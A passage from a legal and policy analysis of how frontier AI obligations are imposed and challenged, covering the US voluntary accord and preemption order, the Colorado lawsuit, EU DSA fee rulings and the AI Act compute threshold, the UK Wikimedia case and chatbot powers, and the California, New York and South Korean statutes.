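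The prospect of legislation may also give companies a reason to comply. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Companies that comply can argue that a statute is unnecessary, while a visible failure would help supporters of a statute. The strength of this incentive depends on whether companies think Congress and the president would enact a law. Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing" gives them little reason to expect his support for one.

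#### Suing over a broken promise

The government could not easily sue for breach of contract, because it seems to have promised the companies nothing in return, but it might have a case for deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a broken public promise as deceptive if it would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. For example, American companies voluntarily certified under the Privacy Shield that they followed European data protection principles, and the FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

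The accord helps such a case by addressing customers directly. The text quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says the four layers will give "its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. A company that announced it had an independent auditor when it had none would be in serious legal trouble. The case would be harder if the company had hired an auditor but shown it very little, because the promise does not specify how much access the auditor gets. A company that missed its board meeting could defend itself by pointing to the word "aim" in the accord. A company that publicly withdrew from the accord would no longer be misleading anyone about what it will do.

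The remedy is also modest. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek fines only if the company disobeys. The FTC may not want to sue, since Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chair in 2025, is another vice chair of the task force. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and could act on their own, and investors could sue if a company misled them about its safety controls.

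#### Challenging the pressure to volunteer

A developer that felt forced to share its model would first need a government decision it could challenge in court. A request with no legal consequences is generally not a final action that courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the government carried out a threat by imposing export controls, the export statute would exempt those controls from ordinary court review.

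The First Amendment offers a better argument. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, to proceed with a lawsuit against a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats to suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company saw the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

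A developer would have a strong case on the second factor, because Commerce had just demonstrated its export powers. An explicit threat would be harder to prove, since a polite request for a limited launch is not obviously coercion, even two weeks after a competitor lost access to its market. The company would also have to show either that releasing a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled, or that officials were punishing it for criticising them. Anthropic showed such punishment in California partly by using officials' public attacks on it as evidence, but a quiet telephone call might leave no such evidence.

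In practice, few developers would sue, because a lawsuit could last for years and antagonise the government, a large customer, whereas a developer that agrees to testing gets its model to market within weeks. Users who lose access to a model have even less chance in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims by social media users because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

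### Cooperation or binding law

The administration's case for cooperation rests partly on speed. Its agencies finished the testing framework in 60 days, while the quarterly reports that Biden's government wanted had not begun 15 months after his order. Officials can update a classified benchmark as soon as models improve, without a public consultation. Publishing the benchmark might also reveal to attackers which capabilities worry the government most. The June order says the country leads in AI because it refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Sacks said after the accord was signed that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

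Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start". The Center for American Progress goes further, arguing that secret, informal control is more dangerous than a statute because nobody can check whether officials use it fairly. It imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public text of the June order does not prohibit it, and the framework itself is secret.

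The think tank wants Congress to set public requirements for frontier models and perhaps let the president restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and Congress might be able to override it. Such a law would give the president a clearer power over AI models than any existing statute does, while a developer would know what the government could demand and could contest a refusal. The administration's approach works better while companies cooperate willingly, but it provides no good way to deal with a developer that refuses or to protect one that officials treat unfairly.

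Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. If so, Congress would have tested methods and experienced staff to build on. It would still have to decide whether an intelligence agency should keep choosing which models the rules cover.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel state law

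While the administration relied on voluntary measures, some states passed binding laws, including California's and New York's on frontier models. In an order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump tried to stop the state laws he considered most onerous.

An executive order cannot directly preempt state AI laws. *Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. The clause does not cover a president's policy preferences. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let President George W. Bush use a memorandum to set aside Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though he wanted to carry out an international court's judgment.

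Congress can preempt a state law expressly. It can also do so by implication, for example if nobody could obey both the state law and a federal statute. A federal agency's rule can have the same effect, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The December order therefore gives tasks to agencies whose powers differ greatly:

| Agency | Task under the order | Power to preempt a state AI law |
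|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states | None; it must persuade a court |
| Commerce Department | List onerous state laws and withhold some broadband money | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Strong for telecommunications, doubtful for AI |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws | None by policy statement; some by formal rule |

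#### The communications regulator

The FCC has the most explicit power to preempt state law. The Communications Act lets it override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but an AI model is not a telecommunications service. At most, a chatbot might be an "information service", a category over which the commission has much less power.

After the FCC gave up its stricter net neutrality rules for broadband in 2017, it tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not preempt state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate. An FCC disclosure standard for AI models would probably fail for the same reason. If it affected the whole industry, it would also face the major questions doctrine.

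#### The trade regulator

The order's theory about the FTC is more ingenious. It says some state laws force developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs". If altering an output deceives customers, a developer could not obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, so federal law would prevail.

This argument could succeed against a state law that actually required false answers. But Colorado's 2024 law, the order's main example, concerns discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. A lender's score for an applicant is a prediction, and changing how a model calculates it does not necessarily deceive anybody. A policy statement is also not binding, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the statute means. A formal commission rule on specific deceptive practices could override a state law that directly conflicts with it, but making one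 requires much more procedure and evidence.

#### Broadband money

Commerce must also make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, including a binding promise by the state not to enforce an AI law while it receives the money.

A state that loses a grant may repeal a law that no court would have struck down. But Congress created the broadband programme to extend internet access, and a state could argue that Commerce has no authority to add a condition about AI. The state could also point out that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar provision, which would have tied broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation.

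The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish its list. The department had still not done so that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay held up the funding conditions and also pushed back the FCC's deadline to start its proceeding, which depends on when the list appears.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

The Justice Department acted sooner, in a case xAI had already brought against Colorado's AI law. The law, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 30 June 2026, was the first comprehensive American statute on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression,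 according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. It wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and block it, arguing that Colorado violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races or sexes, which the department says forces them to discriminate. It also exempts some discrimination intended to advance diversity. The department did not claim that Trump's order had displaced the law.

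The challenge to the exemption is more likely to succeed, since the Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences, most notably in its 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions. If a court accepted the argument about unintentional differences and barred Colorado from restricting them, the ruling could also threaten federal employment law, which has restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects for decades.

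xAI's speech claim could have awkward consequences for the government. If courts accept that a model is protected expression, a developer whose launch officials had delayed would find it much easier to bring a claim under *Vullo*.

The federal court paused enforcement of the law before any court had ruled on these arguments, and a compromise bill in Colorado, SB 26-189, removes the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The administration can reasonably count this as a success, but it is hard to know how much its intervention contributed. Colorado had postponed the law before, and Jenner & Block describes the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, as already sceptical of it. If the legislature replaces the disputed duties, the court may dismiss the case as moot, leaving other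 states with no precedent on what they may require.

Suing states one at a time is slow, and the other arguments in the December order are not obviously stronger. The order directs the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

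### The case for one national policy

The administration's best argument against state laws is the practical one that developers normally release the same model in every state. The order says that 50 different sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford large legal departments. One strict state can also effectively set policy for the whole country, because a separate model for its residents may cost more than following its rules everywhere.

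But the order would stop state laws before any federal law replaces them. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs the administration to act against the states until one exists. If the administration succeeded and Congress then failed to act, developers would have only voluntary commitments in the areas those state laws had covered. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but only from the legislation it directs the president's advisers to draft, so it doesn't prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law.

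Congress could address both concerns by preempting state rules and enacting federal duties in the same statute. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt certain state laws. States could legislate again after the preemption expired if the federal rules proved too weak, but developers would then face the differing state laws they had hoped to avoid.

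## EU and UK rulings on delegated rules for online platforms

American presidents have mostly relied on older statutes for powers over AI, but the European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws, including the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has a chapter on general-purpose models. These laws set out what officials may decide later and by what procedure, so companies tend to sue over whether officials followed them. In August 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, lost such a case against the British government. Meta and TikTok won one against the European Commission, the EU's executive, the following month.

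### Delegated acts and implementing acts

The EU treaties give the Commission two ways to add detail to a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. A *delegated act*, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, supplements the law or amends parts of it. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and it can let Parliament or the Council veto each act or revoke the power. An *implementing act*, under Article 291, only sets uniform conditions for applying the law. Committees of national officials oversee these acts and can sometimes block them. Parliament can object that an implementing act exceeds the powers granted by the law, but it cannot veto the act.

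Neither delegated nor implementing acts may settle the "essential elements" of a subject, which must be set out in the legislation itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats an element as essential if it requires a political choice between competing interests or interferes heavily with fundamental rights. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it annulled rules on sea patrols that let border guards stop ships and take the people on board elsewhere, because it held that only the legislature could decide to grant such powers. In principle, this limit is stricter than the American nondelegation test.

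### The supervisory fee judgments

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the Commission to supervise the largest platforms and charge them for the cost. Each platform's share must be proportionate to its average number of monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires the Commission to set the "detailed methodology and procedures" in a delegated act and then each company's fee in an implementing act.

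The Commission's delegated act, adopted in March 2023, listed only three possible sources for user counts: the company's own figures, answers to information requests, and "any other information available". When officials set the first fees that November, they found that companies counted users differently and that some kept their figures confidential. They made their own estimates instead, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached the method to each company's bill as an annex.

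In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court accepted the use of one method for all platforms. The fee depends on a platform's size relative to the others, so the judges thought a common method was fairer than comparing figures that companies had produced in their own ways. But they held that the method belonged in the delegated act. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state, and Parliament and the Council can then object. By putting the method in an annex, the Commission had avoided that scrutiny.

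The Commission said the annex only explained its reasoning. The court answered that a long document, worded in general terms and applied to every platform, was a methodology. The Commission also argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would need updating every year as estimating techniques improved. The court was not persuaded, because the Digital Services Act itself gives changing markets and technology as the reason for having delegated acts on user numbers. Regulators of AI models will probably also argue that their methods change too fast to be set in delegated acts, but this ruling gives that argument little support.

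The judgment calls the user count an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee because the fee cannot be calculated without it. The court therefore held that the count had to go in the same delegated act as the rest of the fee rules. "Essential" does not have its Article 290 meaning here, since an element that is essential in that sense cannot be left to a delegated act.

The court annulled the fees for Facebook and Instagram on the same day and for the same reason, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both cases.

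#### Why the fees stayed in force

Neither company got its money back. EU judges may keep an annulled measure in effect where legal certainty requires it, and the General Court had found no error in the duty to pay, which comes from the Digital Services Act itself. Immediate refunds could have left the Commission short of money for supervision, and it could not quickly send out a corrected bill because it first had to put the method into a delegated act. The court therefore kept the fees in force for a reasonable period of up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

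The Commission said the ruling required only a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), but it appealed in both cases. It filed the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported the TikTok appeal as well. A judgment under appeal is not final, so the 12 months do not run while the appeals are pending.

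Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026, when the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed eleven fee cases in progress. By then, Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando had also brought cases. Companies have now contested the fees for each of three consecutive years, though some of these cases may raise different complaints. They still paid the full €54.8 million charged in 2025 on time. The Commission could have avoided the original defect by including the method in its 2023 delegated act.

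### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria listed in an annex, such as the number of users.

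Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. Article 97 limits the power in several ways:

- It lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.
- Either institution can revoke it at any time.
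- The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it acts.
- An amendment takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

Parliament can veto a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, so 361 of 720 must vote against it regardless of turnout. The Council needs a qualified majority. Both thresholds are hard to reach, so the Commission's technical adjustments will usually take effect.

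The legislature made the political choice when it decided to regulate models at the frontier, and the 10²⁵ threshold is a rebuttable way of identifying them. This weakens the argument that the threshold is itself an essential element on the grounds that it largely decides which companies face the heaviest duties. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ as training runs grow would fit the purpose of the power, but lowering it to 10²² would not, because it would bring in many models nowhere near the frontier and contradict the act's definition.

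A developer can rarely challenge the AI Act directly, because the treaty lets a company challenge legislation only if it affects that company individually, and only within about two months. The developer could instead wait for the Commission to designate its model or fine the company, then argue that the delegated act behind the decision is invalid. TikTok's lawyers used this approach against parts of the fee regulation.

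### Which AI duties rest on the act itself

| Instrument | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | Binding |
| Delegated acts | The compute threshold, the criteria for designation, and the lists of required documents | Binding, subject to veto |
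| Code of practice | How to carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Voluntary, but signatories can rely on it |
| Commission guidelines | How to count compute, and who counts as a model's developer | Not binding on companies or courts |

A developer that breaks the duties in the first two rows risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

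The code of practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code went well beyond the act. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Under the safety chapter, independent evaluators would normally test a model, whereas Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art but does not specify who must run them. Meta could use its own staff and argue that their tests were just as good. The Commission would then have to prove a breach of Article 55 itself, not just of the code.

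The 2024 text also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Approval would give the code more legal weight, but an implementing act cannot add duties that are not in the legislation. If the Commission tried to use one to make independent testing a universal requirement, Meta would have a good argument against it.

The guidelines, also from July 2025, are closer to the annex in the fee cases. They explain how to estimate training compute, and they treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Suppose a developer calculates that its model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the Commission, following the guidelines, gets 1.1 × 10²⁵ and fines it for failing to notify. The developer could argue that Article 53(5) provides for delegated acts on methods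 of measuring compute for a model's documentation, so the Commission should have adopted one.

The Commission would have a stronger defence of its AI Act guidelines than it had against TikTok. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission "shall" lay down the fee method in a delegated act, while Article 53(5) of the AI Act only empowers it to adopt one. The guidelines also leave a developer free to defend a different count of its training computation. A court would therefore probably let the guidelines stand as a statement of the Commission's views, but it would still decide for itself what counts as computation used for training. No reported judgment has yet tested the threshold, the code or the guidelines.

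The act's timetable shows that provisions the legislature wrote itself are much harder to change. The duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and industry wanted more time. The Commission had no power to postpone them by delegated act, so in November 2025 it proposed an amending law. In 2026, Parliament and the Council passed amendments that moved most of these duties to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 stayed in the act.

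### Wikimedia's challenge to the UK categories

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also reserves its heaviest duties for a small group of services, called Category 1, and leaves a minister to define the group by regulation. Under the regulations of February 2025, a service is in Category 1 if it has a "content recommender system" and more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share each other's posts. The communications regulator, Ofcom, recommended these thresholds to identify services where content can go viral.

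Wikipedia has about 26 million UK users a month. Most look things up and never see a recommendation, but the regulations define a recommender system as any algorithm that affects how users may encounter other users' content. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed, a tool that helps volunteer moderators check new articles, might meet that definition.

Category 1 services must let users filter out contributions from people who have not verified their identity. On Wikipedia, this could make an article unreadable. The first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II comes from 11 authors, according to the High Court's judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Wikimedia said it might have to cut its British readership by about three quarters to get below the Category 1 threshold. It sued with a volunteer editor who feared for their safety if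 they had to reveal their name.

Mr Justice Johnson considered four grounds in August 2025 and rejected all of them.

Wikimedia first argued that the minister had ignored how a service's size and features affect the spread of content, which the act required him to consider. It said he had thought only about features central to a service and overlooked marginal ones like the New Pages Feed. The judge said the act required a general assessment across a vast number of services, and the minister did not have to study every way a feature might work.

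Wikimedia also called the regulation irrational because it covered services where nothing goes viral. Johnson accepted that the criteria were imperfect, but said nobody had offered a worked-out alternative. Officials had considered exempting charities and services without advertising, and had warned that a late change could open loopholes. Evidence that ministers knew Wikipedia might be covered helped the government because it showed that they had considered the problem.

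Wikimedia's best point on rationality was that blunt rules make most sense where officials face thousands of decisions, as with welfare benefits. Fewer than 20 services were likely to fall into Category 1, so Ofcom could have judged each one individually. The judge agreed that this context differed from welfare benefits, but concluded that Parliament had required general criteria based on users and features. In 2024, a junior minister had similarly said that the act left the government little choice when she "reluctantly" accepted the thresholds.

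The human rights ground failed because only a victim of a breach can sue under the Human Rights Act, and Wikimedia would not assert that the regulation covered Wikipedia. It had told Ofcom that the regulation did not. That position was sensible with the regulator, where a narrow reading would solve the problem, but it left the court with no actual breach to consider. Johnson pointed out that Wikimedia could have asked him to decide what the regulation meant. The discrimination ground failed for the same reason, and he also found no evidence that Parliament had aimed only at for-profit companies.

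#### What the judge left open

Johnson stressed that his ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia, and it left three ways the site might still avoid this. Ofcom had to interpret the regulation compatibly with human rights as far as possible, which might exclude Wikipedia. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1, Wikimedia could challenge that decision. And if the regulation did cover Wikipedia and made the site unworkable, the minister might have to amend the rules or grant an exemption.

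In July 2026 Ofcom took the first route. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Wikimedia's lawyer, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), attributes the decision to "a novel reading of the law". Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* does not include the reasoning. But Wikipedia's 26 million users put it far above the lower threshold, so Ofcom must have decided that it lacks either a recommender system or a sharing function as the regulation defines them.

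Ofcom could still decide to place Wikipedia in Category 1. It has put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" Category 1 services because the site has at least three quarters of the 34 million users that the higher threshold requires. Services on the list have no extra duties, but Wikimedia still wants a permanent exemption.

The lawsuit also delayed the extra duties for every other platform. Ofcom had planned to publish the register in summer 2025 but postponed it because of the case, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. The extra duties will not begin until 2027. If a platform on the register appeals to the Upper Tribunal, its extra duties are suspended until the tribunal decides, according to Ofcom's *FAQs categorisation*. In India, a platform's objection to a three-hour takedown notice does not automatically suspend the notice.

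### Ministerial powers over chatbots

Ofcom's register includes ChatGPT, but only its search function. Ofcom notes that the listing is not a finding that the extra duties apply to the rest of the chatbot. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and content that users share, and a private conversation with a chatbot is neither.

This gap became a political problem after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot. In March 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already near the end of its passage through Parliament. The clause would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to "minimise or mitigate the risks of harm"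 from illegal AI-generated content (quoted in Computing, *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*). A second bill, on children's wellbeing and schools, would let them amend other acts to restrict children's access to online services.

Both proposals would create Henry VIII powers. The government wanted them so it could "act fast" and respond "within months" when evidence of harm emerged, according to Pinsent Masons. The original Online Safety Act had taken years to pass.

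Many members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, agreed that chatbots needed regulating but disliked the method. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, complained on 18 March that the "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). The clause allowed a minister to regulate chatbots but did not require it. Another independent peer called the new clauses "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10" and said that earlier regulations under the Online Safety Act had been poorly explained.

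That day the Lords voted for Kidron's alternative, which wrote the duty into the bill itself. It would require companies to assess and reduce their chatbots' risks, with up to five years in prison for breaches (Figueiredo, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, 2026). In April the elected House of Commons rejected the proposal to criminalise developers (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Ministers instead offered a progress report by December 2026, which one peer said would protect "absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament).

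Both bills became law at the end of April, and the government is expected to use them to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

#### How courts could review the new rules

The power's link to illegal content limits what ministers can do with it. Yan quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, who warns of "a partial solution" because the clause had to fit a bill about crime, while many worries about chatbots are about addiction and mental health. A rule requiring chatbots to discourage emotional dependence would be hard to justify as a response to illegal content.

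British courts also tend to read Henry VIII powers narrowly. In *Public Law Project* (2016) the UK Supreme Court considered a minister's plan to deny most civil legal aid to people who had not lived in the country long enough. The parent statute let him change which kinds of case qualified, but the court unanimously held that it did not let him exclude a group of people because of where they had lived.

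A human rights challenge might achieve less against a regulation that amends an act than it could have in the Wikimedia case. Courts can quash an ordinary regulation that breaches human rights, but the Human Rights Act treats a regulation as primary legislation to the extent that it amends an act. If ministers wrote a chatbot duty directly into the Online Safety Act and it restricted lawful speech too heavily, judges would probably have to interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights, which would leave it in force. Ministers could therefore give a rule much of an act's protection from the courts after a single yes-or-no vote in each house.

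## Ways to write frontier AI obligations that last

British ministers can now write rules for chatbots quickly, but a later minister could use the same powers to weaken them. An obligation on frontier developers can fail because a court annuls it, a new government revokes it, or the technology makes it obsolete. Drafters can guard against all three, although protecting against one often has drawbacks elsewhere. The ratings below assume American law.

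| Design | Protection against annulment | Protection against revocation | Protection against obsolescence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute that states the duty and delegates only the details | Strong | Strong | Good for the details | Legislators must agree on the duty |
| Express but open-ended power over frontier AI | Fair | Weak | Strong | Each government decides how much to regulate |
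| Statutory threshold that an agency may update | Strong | Fair | Strong, if it can move both ways | Companies will lobby the agency |
| Severability clause | Limits the damage | None | None | The remainder may not work alone |
| Independent regulator | None | Weak in the US, better in Britain | Good, with enough staff | Voters have less control |
| Procurement condition | Strong | Weak | Strong | Covers only suppliers |
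| State statute | Strong against federal delegation arguments | Strong against a new president | Depends on the state | Congress can preempt it |

### One testing duty, drafted three ways

Suppose the US government wants developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. How long that requirement lasts depends heavily on which legal instrument the government uses to impose it.

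#### Under an old general statute

The Federal Trade Commission could write a rule under its power to define unfair business practices:

> It is an unfair practice to release a frontier model without first testing it for dangerous capabilities.

By statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC would argue that nobody can avoid a biological attack. It could also cite *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which an appeals court let it treat careless data security as unfair.

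The rule would probably fail, though the argument for it is respectable. It would control the launch of every leading AI product under words that Congress wrote for commerce in general, so a court would very likely apply the major questions doctrine and find that Congress had not clearly authorized the rule. The act also lets the commission make such rules only against practices that are "prevalent". Since the leading developers already test their models, the commission would have trouble showing that releasing untested ones is common. Even if the rule survived, a new majority on the commission could repeal it.

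#### Under a new but vague grant

Congress might instead pass a short statute:

> The Secretary of Commerce may regulate advanced artificial intelligence as the public interest requires.

The secretary then issues the testing rule. Commerce is in a much better position than the trade commission, because Congress has plainly given it authority over AI. In the tariff case, Justice Gorsuch did not read "regulate" to include the power to tax, but requiring a safety test is an ordinary way to regulate a product. The rule would probably survive the major questions doctrine, though a rule requiring a licence for each release would be less likely to.

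A nondelegation challenge is a more serious risk than usual here because the grant of authority reaches the whole economy. The Supreme Court accepted a "public interest" standard for broadcasting licences in 1943, but that standard covered only one industry. Even so, a court would more likely read the grant as limited to safety than strike it down.

The main weakness is political. Because the statute says "may", a secretary who thinks the public interest requires no testing can repeal the rule after taking comments, and no duty would remain for a court to enforce.

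#### Under a new specific grant

A longer statute could put the duty in the act itself:

> (a) No developer may release a covered model before testing whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human direction, evade its developer's control, or materially help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
>
> (b) A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Secretary may raise or lower this threshold by rule to cover models presenting these dangers.
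>
> (c) The Secretary shall prescribe test methods by rule. Until then, developers shall use the best methods in general use.
>
> (d) The developer shall file the results 30 days before release. Release does not require approval.

The major questions doctrine has little bearing on paragraph (a), because Congress has imposed the duty itself. The listed dangers also give the secretary a policy to follow when changing the threshold, which should satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Paragraph (d) keeps the filing from becoming an unofficial licence.

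Companies could still challenge the test methods as arbitrary. If they won, the fallback in paragraph (c) would apply and the duty would continue. The fallback would also apply if the secretary never prescribed any methods. A president who disliked the duty would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

The drawback of a fixed list is that officials could not require tests for a danger Congress had not included, such as models manipulating financial markets. Congress could add "and dangers of comparable gravity", but developers could then dispute in court what that phrase covers.

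### What California, New York and South Korea left to officials

California enacted the first American statute specifically on frontier AI safety in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers set almost all the terms themselves. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments, but they choose which tests to run.

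Under SB 53, state officials receive reports of safety incidents and may accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. Because officials make so few of the rules, there would be little to challenge as ultra vires. But the threshold can go out of date before the legislature votes to change it.

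New York copied much of this in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York delegated more. The final version, signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office may adopt rules as needed to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

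A power to implement an act probably does not include changing whom the act covers. New York's courts have their own limits on delegation. In the best-known case, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court annulled a health council's indoor smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. In 2014 the same court relied on *Boreali* to annul New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The new office could safely specify what an incident report must contain, but if it cut the compute threshold by a factor of ten, a developer would have a strong case against the change.

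South Korea took the opposite approach and left the threshold to a presidential decree. Its AI Basic Act requires safety measures for systems whose training compute exceeds that threshold, which is 10²⁶ total operations according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). (The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the figure in operations per second.) Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report on how they do so.

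The act also delegates much more than the threshold. Its list of "high-impact" uses of AI ends with any other area of significant impact that a decree adds, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the act itself gives little detail on the scope of its obligations or on which companies they bind.

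| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶, in the statute | 10²⁶, in the statute | 10²⁶, in a presidential decree |
| Main duties | In the statute | In the statute | Outlined in the statute, with details in the decree and guidelines |
| Officials' rulemaking power | Narrow, mainly on incident reporting | Whatever is needed to implement the act | Broad |
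| Who can change the threshold | The legislature | The legislature | The president |

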